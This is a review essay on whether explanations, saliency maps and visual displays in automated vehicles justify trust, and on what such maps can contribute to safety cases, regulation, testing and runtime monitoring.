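In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a car's explanations affect how people judge its driving. They made short videos of a simulated car in difficult traffic, for example when a pedestrian jumps into the road or another driver runs a red light. Each of the 232 participants watched nine scenes three times. The car drove identically each time, but the dashboard showed a different message, which a synthetic voice also read aloud.

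One version of the message was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another had the right action but the wrong reason, with a cyclist in place of the pedestrian. The third also had the wrong action, such as a merge to the right while the car was slowing down. The analysis covers the 24 scenes in which the researchers judged the driving faultless.

| | Accurate message | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
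|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People lost confidence in the car's driving even though the driving had not changed. Their confidence was lower by about another half point when the announced action would have caused a crash if carried out. When asked afterwards what had influenced their decisions to rely on the car, they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important than its driving ability.

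Trusting a car's driving less after it gives a wrong explanation can be reasonable. Suppose 10 percent of cars have a serious defect, and defective cars give a wrong explanation 50 percent of the time while other cars do so 5 percent of the time. A passenger who hears a wrong explanation should raise the probability of a defect from 10 to about 53 percent, even if the car has just braked perfectly. If both groups gave wrong explanations equally often, the passenger would learn nothing about the driving. Which case applies depends on whether the message comes from the system that drives the car or from a separate program that describes it. In the experiment, the researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the errors carried no information about the driving.

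If people judge competence from explanations, they might place undeserved confidence in a car that drives badly but gives good explanations. Kaufman and colleagues did not test this, because their car always drove well. They also had no group that watched the videos without explanations, so their experiment shows only that wrong explanations lower confidence compared with accurate ones, not that accurate ones raise it. Participants gave a confidence rating of 5.16 with accurate explanations, but people who saw none might have given the same rating or a higher one.

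The study's design may also partly explain the size of the drop. Each person saw the same drive three times with different messages, which draws attention to the messages and invites comparison. All the answers were also stated preferences from people who were watching a screen and could not take over the steering.

### Vague and specific explanations

An explanation can also avoid errors by being vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied how passengers respond when detailed explanations reveal mistakes in a car's perception in *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024). Their "paradox" is that such detail may help developers and remote operators but needlessly worry passengers, who may not want to know, for example, that the software has mistaken a van for a bus.

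The 39 participants wore virtual reality headsets and took three simulated rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the spoken explanations were vague, calling pedestrians "road users" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", whatever its colour. On the other two, the explanations were specific and exposed every perception error. One of these rides had 1 error in 22 explanations, and the other had 12 in 24. None of the errors affected the driving, and the car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions throughout.

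| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious, and felt less safe, with 50 percent errors than with 5 percent. Their wish to take over rose by about half a point on average. This increase was not significant (p = 0.61 after correction for multiple comparisons), but with 39 people the experiment could easily have missed a real increase of that size. Passengers wanted to take over significantly more on the ride with 50 percent errors than on the ride with vague explanations, but those rides differed both in how specific the explanations were and in how many errors they revealed, so either could be the reason.

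Vague explanations that hid errors reassured passengers about as well as nearly perfect specific ones. The ratings were 4.89 and 4.93, and the difference was not significant, so they don't support the abstract's claim that the vague explanations made people feel less safe.

That is a reason for concern, because "stopping because of the traffic sign" is true whether or not the software can tell red from green. A car with poor perception could give the same explanation as one with good perception, so by the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, the explanation can't justify trust in the car's perception. However, the vague ride had no set number of hidden errors, so the experiment can't show how much of the passengers' trust was unwarranted.

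The errors may have made passengers more watchful. One passenger said that the wrong explanations had kept them from looking at the buildings, because they wanted to be sure the car was making the right decisions. On the ride with 50 percent errors, passengers' gaze was closest to that of a researcher who had deliberately watched the lane and the relevant road users. But each ride followed a different route, so the difference in gaze could come from the streets instead of the explanations.

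Omeiza and colleagues did not let participants take over, because they wanted everyone to experience the same rides. They measured only whether participants had felt like taking over. Every ride included explanations, so this experiment too can't show whether explanations as such make passengers feel safer.

### Coloured objects, predictions and planned paths

Mark Colley's group has run a series of experiments on visual displays, which are closer to saliency maps because they colour parts of the road scene. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested a display of the output of semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". People watched videos of a ride and imagined the colours appearing on the car's windscreen.

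The first experiment, with 32 people, used a simulated city and error-free colouring. With the fullest version of the windscreen display, trust rose from 4.29 to 5.17, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance, while self-rated situation awareness rose significantly. The second experiment used a video from the German city of Ulm, coloured by a real network, and the colours flickered where its output was uncertain. The 41 participants watched the video with and without the colours. Their self-rated awareness rose from 16.61 to 21.02 with the colours, but trust barely changed, from 3.31 to 3.32.

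The colours also made people think the car was better at recognising road users and signs, though they didn't significantly change ratings of its steering or speed control. The ride was the same in both videos, and the researchers added the colours to the recording afterwards, so the network had no part in the driving. Since nobody compared the ratings with the network's accuracy, it isn't clear whether the higher opinion of the car's recognition was deserved. At least one participant reacted the other way, saying that the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works", and that they had trusted the car too much without it.

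*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of display, alone and in combination: coloured objects, predictions of what other road users would do, and arrows for the car's own planned path. The study divided 216 people into eight groups, one for each possible combination, including no display. Real neural networks produced the coloured objects and the predictions for pedestrians, but the researchers drew all the arrows by hand.

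Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale. Showing predictions did not significantly change trust, but it increased mental workload and lowered people's opinion of the car's perception. Participants' agreement that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation averaged 5.65 out of 7 without predictions and 4.51 with them. Overall situation awareness, also self-rated, did not differ significantly between the eight groups.

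An average of 5.65 is very high for such a sweeping statement about a car that people had seen in only one video, and Colley and colleagues take their results as a sign of overtrust. If they are right, the predictions may have helped by exposing the network's uncertainty. But people also found the predictions cluttered and complex, and may have rated the car lower because they disliked its display, as participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues rated a car lower because of its explanations. The ratings fit both accounts, which have opposite implications for safety.

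The ride in the 2022 study included no driving failure, so the result doesn't show whether a planned path helps people notice a bad plan, as the highlighted route did in the maze experiments. The effect on trust is also unsettled. The planned path raised trust in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), which reports two online experiments with 280 and 238 people. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on how designers draw the path and what the car does in the video.

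*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent experiment in the series, adjusted the display to suit each person. In it, 74 people took simulated rides on three consecutive days. A program could vary 16 features of the display, such as whether it showed the planned path and how transparent the colours were. It looked for settings that improved ratings of trust, perceived safety, predictability, usefulness and appearance while reducing mental workload. After the first day, some people kept the same display and others had theirs adjusted again each day according to their latest ratings. A separate group never saw a display.

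Average trust among people whose displays kept changing rose from 4.3 out of 5 on the first day to 4.5 on the second and 4.7 on the third. Perceived safety and predictability also rose, and mental workload fell. Over the three days combined, these people trusted the car significantly more than those with fixed displays. However, the gap did not widen significantly from day to day, so part of it may have existed before the later adjustments.

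The program searched for the display people rated best, but it did not make the simulated car any safer. A display that hid the car's weaknesses could score as well as one that helped people understand them. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure situation awareness, takeovers or actual safety, and that the optimised displays could affect how people monitor the car. If a carmaker used this method on a defective system, it could efficiently find a display that creates unwarranted trust.

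### Testing what drivers noticed

The awareness scores in the 2021 and 2022 experiments came from people's ratings of their own attention and understanding. Gao, Wu and colleagues tested awareness directly in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022). Twenty drivers sat in a simulator and had to be ready to take over while the car drove itself through a city. At some junctions, the display drew boxes around pedestrians and other cars that might cross the car's path. The researchers then froze the scene, hid all the road users, and asked the drivers to locate them from memory.

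Drivers correctly located 60 percent of the road users with boxes and 52 percent of those without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.14). These averages combine opposite effects. In light traffic, a box clearly helped drivers notice a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, who was otherwise easy to overlook. In dense traffic, boxes around cars in the middle of the view made drivers less likely to remember where those cars were.

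Gao and colleagues suggest that the boxes added to the load on drivers already busy with dense traffic and gave them no new information, since the cars were easy to see anyway. This is plausible, but with 20 drivers and separate tests for many road users, some of the effects could be due to chance. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on self-rated awareness, because a driver whose view is full of coloured boxes may feel well informed and overlook a car directly ahead.

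The boxes also marked the right objects. A harder test would leave one pedestrian without a box, as a faulty perception system might, and compare how often drivers noticed that pedestrian with and without boxes on the other objects. If they noticed the pedestrian less often with the boxes, the display would be drawing attention away from people the car had failed to detect.

### Whether people take over when they need to

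Displays of uncertainty provide the most relevant evidence on takeovers. They show how well the automation is working rather than what the car has detected. Colley and colleagues (2021) summarise two earlier experiments. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a face-like symbol when the automation reached its limits. Drivers who saw it took over with more time left before a collision and reported more trust and awareness. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers bars indicating how able the car was to keep driving itself. These drivers took over faster than drivers who saw no bars, but trusted the automation less.

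The displays improved takeovers in both experiments, but trust rose in one and fell in the other. A researcher with only the trust ratings would have recommended one display and perhaps rejected the other. Both results also depend on the car detecting its own limits. If the perception software mistakes a pedestrian for part of a hedge with high confidence, an uncertainty display will not warn the driver.

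The way researchers define trust can even put it at odds with a safe takeover. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people supervised a simulated car at 70 miles an hour while searching for the letter Q on a touchscreen. The car could not steer around stopped vehicles, so drivers had to take over or it would brake hard. They earned one point for each Q they found, and lost 15 for getting within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes and 25 for a collision or emergency braking. In different sessions they heard no messages, a message about the obstacle, or that message and a suggested action.

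More information increased trust and improved performance on the letter search. The researchers counted waiting longer before taking control as a sign of trust, and they expected trusting drivers to come closer to hitting the obstacle. Waiting is reasonable if the warnings always come, because drivers can then safely attend to something else. It would be dangerous if a driver had learned to wait for a message and it didn't come, but the experiment didn't test this.

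Researchers also need to count necessary and unnecessary takeovers separately, as hits and false alarms. If a display halves the number of takeovers, it might have spared people many unnecessary ones or caused them to miss the few that were needed. The highway experiment with critical states left this question open. Answering it would take an experiment in which the car sometimes fails and sometimes drives well, and people can actually take control of it, at least in a simulator.

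Evidence from cars on the road is more realistic, but the effect of the display is harder to isolate. An accident investigation may establish that a driver relied on the automation and stopped watching the road, but it can't show whether the driver would have watched more carefully with a different display, because there is only one drive to examine. Surveys of whether owners understand their car's symbols can't show this either, since someone may understand a symbol and still not look at it. Comparing crash rates between models reveals little about the display because the models also differ in their automation, their drivers and their warnings to inattentive drivers. A manufacturer could isolate the effect by randomly assigning owners different displays with the same driving software and comparing how often they took over late.

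Remote operators face a similar problem, but they may see the road only through a screen. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports two experiments in which people generally perceived hazards as well in partly coloured scenes as in a realistic view, and sometimes better. This is encouraging for displays that pick out a few kinds of object, but an operator using one depends on the software to colour the right things.

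*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022), which looked at people working with automated agents more generally, found that different explanations improved performance and increased trust. Explanations at the first level of situation awareness, perceiving what is there, improved task performance, while those at the second level, understanding what it means, increased trust. Descriptions also had a more positive effect than instructions.

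## What maps can prove in a safety case for a physical controller

Before an automated car carries passengers, its developers often argue in a safety case that it is safe enough to do so. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building such cases, ties the claim of safety to a specific application and operating environment. A case for a delivery robot on a fenced campus therefore doesn't cover the same robot on a public pavement.

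A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the car stops for anyone on a marked crossing in daylight at speeds up to 50 km/h". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a log of simulated approaches to crossings. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. An assessor has to examine that reasoning as well as the evidence, because an accurate log of tests on dry roads is poor support for a claim about driving in rain.

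In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions in ordinary language. Their top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. Notes limit this claim to the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The claim is then divided into narrower ones that must each ultimately be supported by evidence, for example that SimLingo processes camera information properly and that it rejects dangerous instructions.

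### The steps between a bright patch and a safe car

Suppose a developer writes, "The controller attends to pedestrians, so it is safe around them," and attaches 50 saliency maps as evidence. That sentence combines four claims, and each needs its own support.

| Claim | How it could be false | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The map is faithful | The crossing's painted stripes changed the output, and the pedestrian did not | Runs of the same simulated scene with and without the pedestrian |
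| The controller uses the pedestrian correctly | It swerves towards the pedestrian | Its actions with pedestrians at many positions and speeds |
| The action is safe | It brakes too late | Complete runs in simulation and on a track, with measured stopping distances |
| All this holds in unseen conditions | It misses a dark coat at dusk | Tests across the planned range of conditions, then monitoring on the road |

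A map bears directly on only the first of the four claims, and even there a test must support it. An assessor who is 90 percent sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66 percent sure that all four hold (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656).

An engineer can support the claim that the action is safe without the map. If the car stops in time in 10,000 varied approaches, it behaved safely in those approaches whatever its maps look like. The cause of the controller's actions matters more for conditions that weren't tested. If an engineer learns that the car stops because of the painted stripes, they should expect it to fail where people cross an unmarked road, even if it passed every test at a crossing. This seems the best argument for looking inside a controller, since knowing what causes an action helps an engineer judge how far beyond the tested conditions a result holds.

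A saliency map explains a single action, so it supports very little of a safety case, which makes a claim about the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. Shefin and colleagues object to saliency maps for safety-critical agents on similar grounds, because tools for static decisions leave out how each action affects later situations.

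### What physical control adds

A controller's actions change what its sensors record next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. If a car drifts one centimetre to the left in every frame without correcting, then at ten frames a second it is half a metre out of position after five seconds. The camera now shows the road from an angle that may be rare in the training data, where the controller may steer worse, even though each map from those five seconds might look normal.

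Maps made from recordings of human drivers can miss this problem. They show how the controller responds to situations a careful driver got into, but the dangerous situations may be ones the controller would create itself. On the related question of requirements, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, recommend analysing sequences of steps, because it is hard to say which single action is safe in which situation.

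Serious failures should also be rare in any controller that reaches an assessor. If a car fails on one approach in 10,000, maps from a random sample of 50 approaches have about a 0.5 percent chance of including one from a failure.

An operator who has to intervene has little time to interpret a picture. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels about 28 metres if the operator takes two seconds to read a map and react. A map is better suited to reviewing a controller before a drive or investigating a failure afterwards.

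Many controllers don't take images as input. Imrie and colleagues' example is a simulated delivery vehicle that uses 48 range readings, 16 each for its destination, the unsafe zones and an obstacle. An engineer could draw the scores as three rings around the vehicle, but it isn't obvious how much a good controller should respond to the obstacle reading 22.5 degrees to the left.

Joint angles are even harder to interpret. In a robot arm with two half-metre links, the hand is in the same place with the shoulder at 30 degrees and the elbow at +30 as with the shoulder at 60 and the elbow at −30. Whether the hand is about to hit someone depends on both angles together, so an engineer can't judge this from a separate score for each joint. The engineer can still compute the scores, but they lack most of the intuitive meaning that makes a bright patch over a pedestrian so persuasive and occasionally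 useful.

### How much a good-looking map should change an assessor's mind

A hypothetical example shows how little evidence a reassuring map may provide. Suppose 10 percent of the controllers that reach an assessor have a certain fault. The maps look right for 95 percent of sound controllers and 80 percent of faulty ones, perhaps because most faults concern timing. For 1,000 controllers, the numbers are as follows.

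| | Map looks right | Map looks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Among the 935 controllers with good-looking maps, 80 are faulty. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after someone has observed a result, leads to the same answer:

P(fault | map looks right) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6%

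The map should lower the assessor's estimate only from 10 to 8.6 percent. If the assessor instead believes that just 5 percent of faulty controllers produce good-looking maps, the same calculation gives 0.005 / 0.860, or about 0.6 percent, which is nearly 15 times too low. The error comes entirely from the assumption about how often faulty controllers produce such maps, and nobody can correct that assumption by studying the map more closely.

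A map that looks wrong is more informative. Of the 65 controllers with such maps, 20 are faulty, so the probability of a fault rises from 10 to about 31 percent. Most of these controllers are sound, but tripling the probability is a good reason to run more tests. With these numbers, maps are much more useful to a developer for finding problems than for reassuring an assessor.

Collecting more maps adds limited evidence because they all come from one controller and one method. Ten good-looking maps would lower the probability of a fault to about 1.9 percent if they were independent evidence. But if the developer trained the controller to highlight pedestrians, or if the method mostly traces outlines, all ten could look right for that reason, even if the controller had a fault.

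Repeated tests of behaviour have a similar limit, which statisticians summarise as the rule of three. If a controller fails with probability p, the chance that it succeeds in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

After 300 simulated crossings without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a car that meets 20 such crossings a day would fail about once every five days. To lower this upper bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

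The rule applies to maps as well. If the pedestrian is bright in all 50 of a developer's maps, the map could still leave out the pedestrian in up to 6 percent of similar scenes. That bound holds only for randomly sampled scenes. Fifty hand-picked examples don't count as 50 trials, and neither do 50 consecutive frames, which show nearly the same scene. The bound also no longer applies once the developer retrains the controller.

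### The case for including explanations

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful argument for putting explanations in a safety case. Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements suit the intended use. Machine learning makes validation difficult because often nobody can write a complete specification. An explanation can help by showing whether a model's predictions depend on sensible factors.

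Jia and colleagues use the example of a model that advises clinicians on when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. A clinician who knows which measurements matter can compare them with the ones the model uses. The researchers conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves" to assure safety. They also advise developers to prefer a model that people can understand directly if it performs about as well as an opaque one.

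The argument applies to driving too, since nobody can write down every appearance a pedestrian might have. But unlike a clinical measurement, a pixel has no name or known meaning, so an engineer has to interpret a bright patch before comparing it with anything, and can make a mistake in doing so. Other researchers have also treated interpretability as a claim that needs an explicit argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, cites an earlier template for arguing that a safety-critical model is interpretable.

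Shefin and colleagues provide a more practical example, though their explanations are graphs of risk forecasts instead of saliency maps. They used the explanations to plan attacks on an agent, and attacking it at half of its steps reduced its safety by about 72 percent. They then added a safety shield, which blocks dangerous actions, and a separate safe policy, and the agent became significantly safer. A safety case could record both the test and the repair, although an assessor would also want to know how much damage an attack planned without the explanations would have done.

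Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* against relying on explanations made after training. They reason that if such an explanation were completely faithful to the model, the model would no longer be opaque and wouldn't need explaining. Any explanation worth adding must therefore be unfaithful, or nobody can know whether it is faithful. They recommend that experts verify and certify what a system does.

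This dilemma is too strict for a saliency map. A map can correctly identify one thing that changed an output without reproducing the whole network, and an engineer can test that limited claim by changing the scene. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, and they mainly criticize using explanations to win users' trust. Their recommendation to verify performance is right for the safety case as a whole.

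Maps can reasonably go in the record of how engineers looked for faults, because an assessor learns more from that record than from a page of sensible-looking maps. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. A map that is dark over a pedestrian is a possible defeater, and the developer should have to address it with tests. If the tests show no problem, the safety case can include both the map and the tests.

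### What laws and standards ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come in two versions. One is a UN Regulation, which becomes binding in the places that apply it. The European Union, Japan and South Korea take part in that system. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to make it law.

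The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the participating governments on 30 July 2026. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could apply from the end of January 2027.

Under both versions, the manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It presents its claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. Inside Global Tech lists the expected evidence as simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after the car goes on sale. It describes no requirement to explain how the controller reaches its decisions.

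The rules leave much to the assessor's judgment. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Developers can therefore choose much of their own evidence, and this approach doesn't rule out saliency maps. An assessor may then have to decide how much the maps prove without a standard test for them.

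A Dutch proposal from October 2026 would continue in the same direction. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would require manufacturers to manage their data, model development, testing and changes through set processes, and regulators would avoid separate test procedures for the AI in each product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's own approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

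The EU's AI Act deals more directly with explanations in its article on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and interpret that output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

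A saliency map could count as an interpretation tool, but Article 14 doesn't require one or set a standard for how faithful it must be. A map that makes overseers more willing to approve whatever the system does could appear to satisfy the clause on interpretation while worsening the automation bias that another clause is meant to limit. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act focuses on the provider's duty to make people aware of the bias and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause it. The experiments on AI advice support that concern, since changing the timing or format of advice changed how often people followed it.

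Article 14 will not apply directly to most cars. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* says the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. But Section B of Annex I includes the laws on vehicle approval and civil aviation, and Article 14 is not among the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, according to the Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments in force since July 2026. Lawmakers can still add similar requirements to the vehicle and aviation laws.

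How the AI Act applies to a robot depends on which product law covers the robot. For products in Section A, the Commission can limit the Act's duties where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

Voluntary standards provide some of the engineering detail. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera system misses a person in a dark coat at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, concerns AI in road vehicles. These documents bind a company only if a law, regulator or contract requires compliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators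 from explanations for the people operating the system. This distinction is useful because a map that helps an engineer choose tests may be useless to a pilot who has two seconds to react.

### Four checks before a map counts as evidence

A developer who wants a map to support a claim should first write down a prediction that could fail. For example, the developer could predict that, in at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen scenes, the pedestrian will score higher than the crossing's stripes, and that removing the pedestrian will change the braking more than removing the stripes will. "The controller looks at relevant objects" is too vague. The developer should also fix the map-making method, the scenes and the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer could easily try several methods, keep the one with the clearest pictures and invent a reason for whatever is bright.

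The next check is to change the scene, as Atrey and colleagues did with games. In a simulator, an engineer can remove the pedestrian, or keep the pedestrian and repaint the road. The engineer should then let the controller drive for several seconds, because a controller with memory may respond late. The map passes if its scores predict which changes alter the driving. If it gives the stripes on the road low scores but removing them makes the car speed up, the map fails, even if it looks sensible.

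A randomised-model control checks for maps that depend more on the camera image than on the controller. The engineer uses the same method to make maps from a copy of the network with random weights, then mixes them with the real ones. If assessors can't tell the two sets apart, the real maps can't support any claim about what the controller has learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, as it is in the randomisation test for image classifiers.

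The final check is a blind trial in which assessors judge a mix of sound controllers and controllers with planted faults, say 20 of each. The faults should include some that ordinary driving tests miss, and some, such as late braking, that have no obvious place on a map. One group of assessors gets the driving results, and the other gets the same results with maps. Neither group knows how many controllers are faulty. The maps are useful if they help assessors tell faulty controllers from sound ones (a higher d′) without making them approve more of the faulty ones.

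Such a trial would also replace the guess in the Bayesian example with a measurement. If the assessors with maps rejected all 20 faulty controllers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 15 percent on the share of faulty controllers they would approve. If they also approved 95 percent of sound controllers, an approval would lower the probability of a fault from 10 percent to at most about 1.7 percent. If the group without maps did equally well, however, that reduction would be due to the driving results.

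Asking more assessors to judge the same 20 controllers would give a better estimate of how much assessors differ, but it would not add new faults. The result also applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones. Nobody can guarantee that, so the team should vary the faults widely and have an outsider choose some of them. This is a lot of work, and many developers would sensibly decide to use maps only for choosing tests, which requires much less proof.

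### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some newer driving models produce a written explanation with each action, such as a statement that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian. Yu and colleagues remark that these explanations help passengers understand the car and feel safer, which increases trust but is not yet evidence of safety. Their analysis of SimLingo lists commentary on the driving scene among the model's functions, but their two argument templates concern whether the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. A safety case built from those templates could succeed even if the commentary had nothing to do with the car's actions. Afroogh and colleagues warn more generally that explanations made to win trust are often unfaithful to what a model computes. A model that produces both the words and the steering could have learned to write "pedestrian" whenever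 it brakes near a crossing. An engineer can test for this by removing the pedestrian and checking whether both the braking and the sentence change, or by altering the written reason before the model chooses an action and checking whether the action changes to match. Until a developer has done this, the commentary deserves at least as much caution as a map, since people in the medical experiments followed wrong advice more readily when it came with text.

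### Testing, monitoring and formal verification

Imrie and colleagues show that developers can gather safety evidence without maps. They adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and applied it to their delivery vehicle, which had to reach its destination before its energy ran out. A verification team tested the trained controller in closed loop, meaning each action determined the next sensor readings. The developers could not see the test plan during development, which made it harder to tailor the controller to the tests.

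| Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The controller met all three targets from random starts but missed two of them when it started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise revising the training and test plans. They found the weakness by testing the controller in a deliberately difficult situation, and they didn't need to know which of the 48 readings it responded to.

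Closed-loop tests are the right kind of evidence, but an assessor still has to check that there were enough trials and that the summary statistic matches the requirement. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8 percent is compatible with a true rate of 57 percent, which would fail the requirement. The drop to 57.6 percent near the obstacle could easily be due to chance. The requirement also limits every mission to fewer than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and an average of 15.5 doesn't show that every mission met it.

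The model-checking column comes from formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish what a system can do. The team divided the vehicle's possible situations into simplified states and estimated the probability of moving between them from 5,000 simulated trials. A program called PRISM then calculated the exact chances of success and collision in this simplified model, which only approximate the chances for the vehicle itself. Each state recorded the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, but not its speed or heading, so a vehicle driving towards the obstacle can be in the same state as one driving away from it.

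A runtime monitor protects the vehicle while it operates. Imrie and colleagues suggest a shield that would replace a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. For a car, a simple monitor could compare the distance to a pedestrian with the distance needed to stop. If the car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, it would have to start braking before the gap shrank to 23 metres, whatever its learned controller commanded. The monitor can work without an explanation of the controller, as long as it detects the pedestrian. If it relies on the same camera software as the controller, both can miss the same person, so a separate sensor such as radar strengthens the protection. The safe action also has to suit the situation, since a sudden stop can be dangerous on a motorway.

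| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | What a map could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop testing | How often the controller fails in the tested conditions | Rare failures need very many trials | Ideas for scenes to test |
| Runtime monitor | That a separate check limits certain dangerous actions | It can miss the same hazards as the controller | Hints about inputs the monitor should check separately |
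| Formal verification | That a property holds in a mathematical model | The model may leave out something important | Hints about what the model should include |
| Saliency map | That an altered input affected an output, if tests confirm it | It contains no measure of safe behaviour | – |

Developers can also avoid part of the problem by training a controller that people can read directly, such as a short set of rules or a decision tree. Saulières counts 54 works of this kind, and another 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque controller. The copy has the same weakness as a map, because it may behave differently from the original in a situation that matters. When the controller itself is readable, an engineer can check the rules it follows one by one. This may be practical for a vehicle with a few range sensors, but it is much harder for a car that drives from camera images, because even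 a rule such as "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" depends on an opaque network to find the pedestrian.
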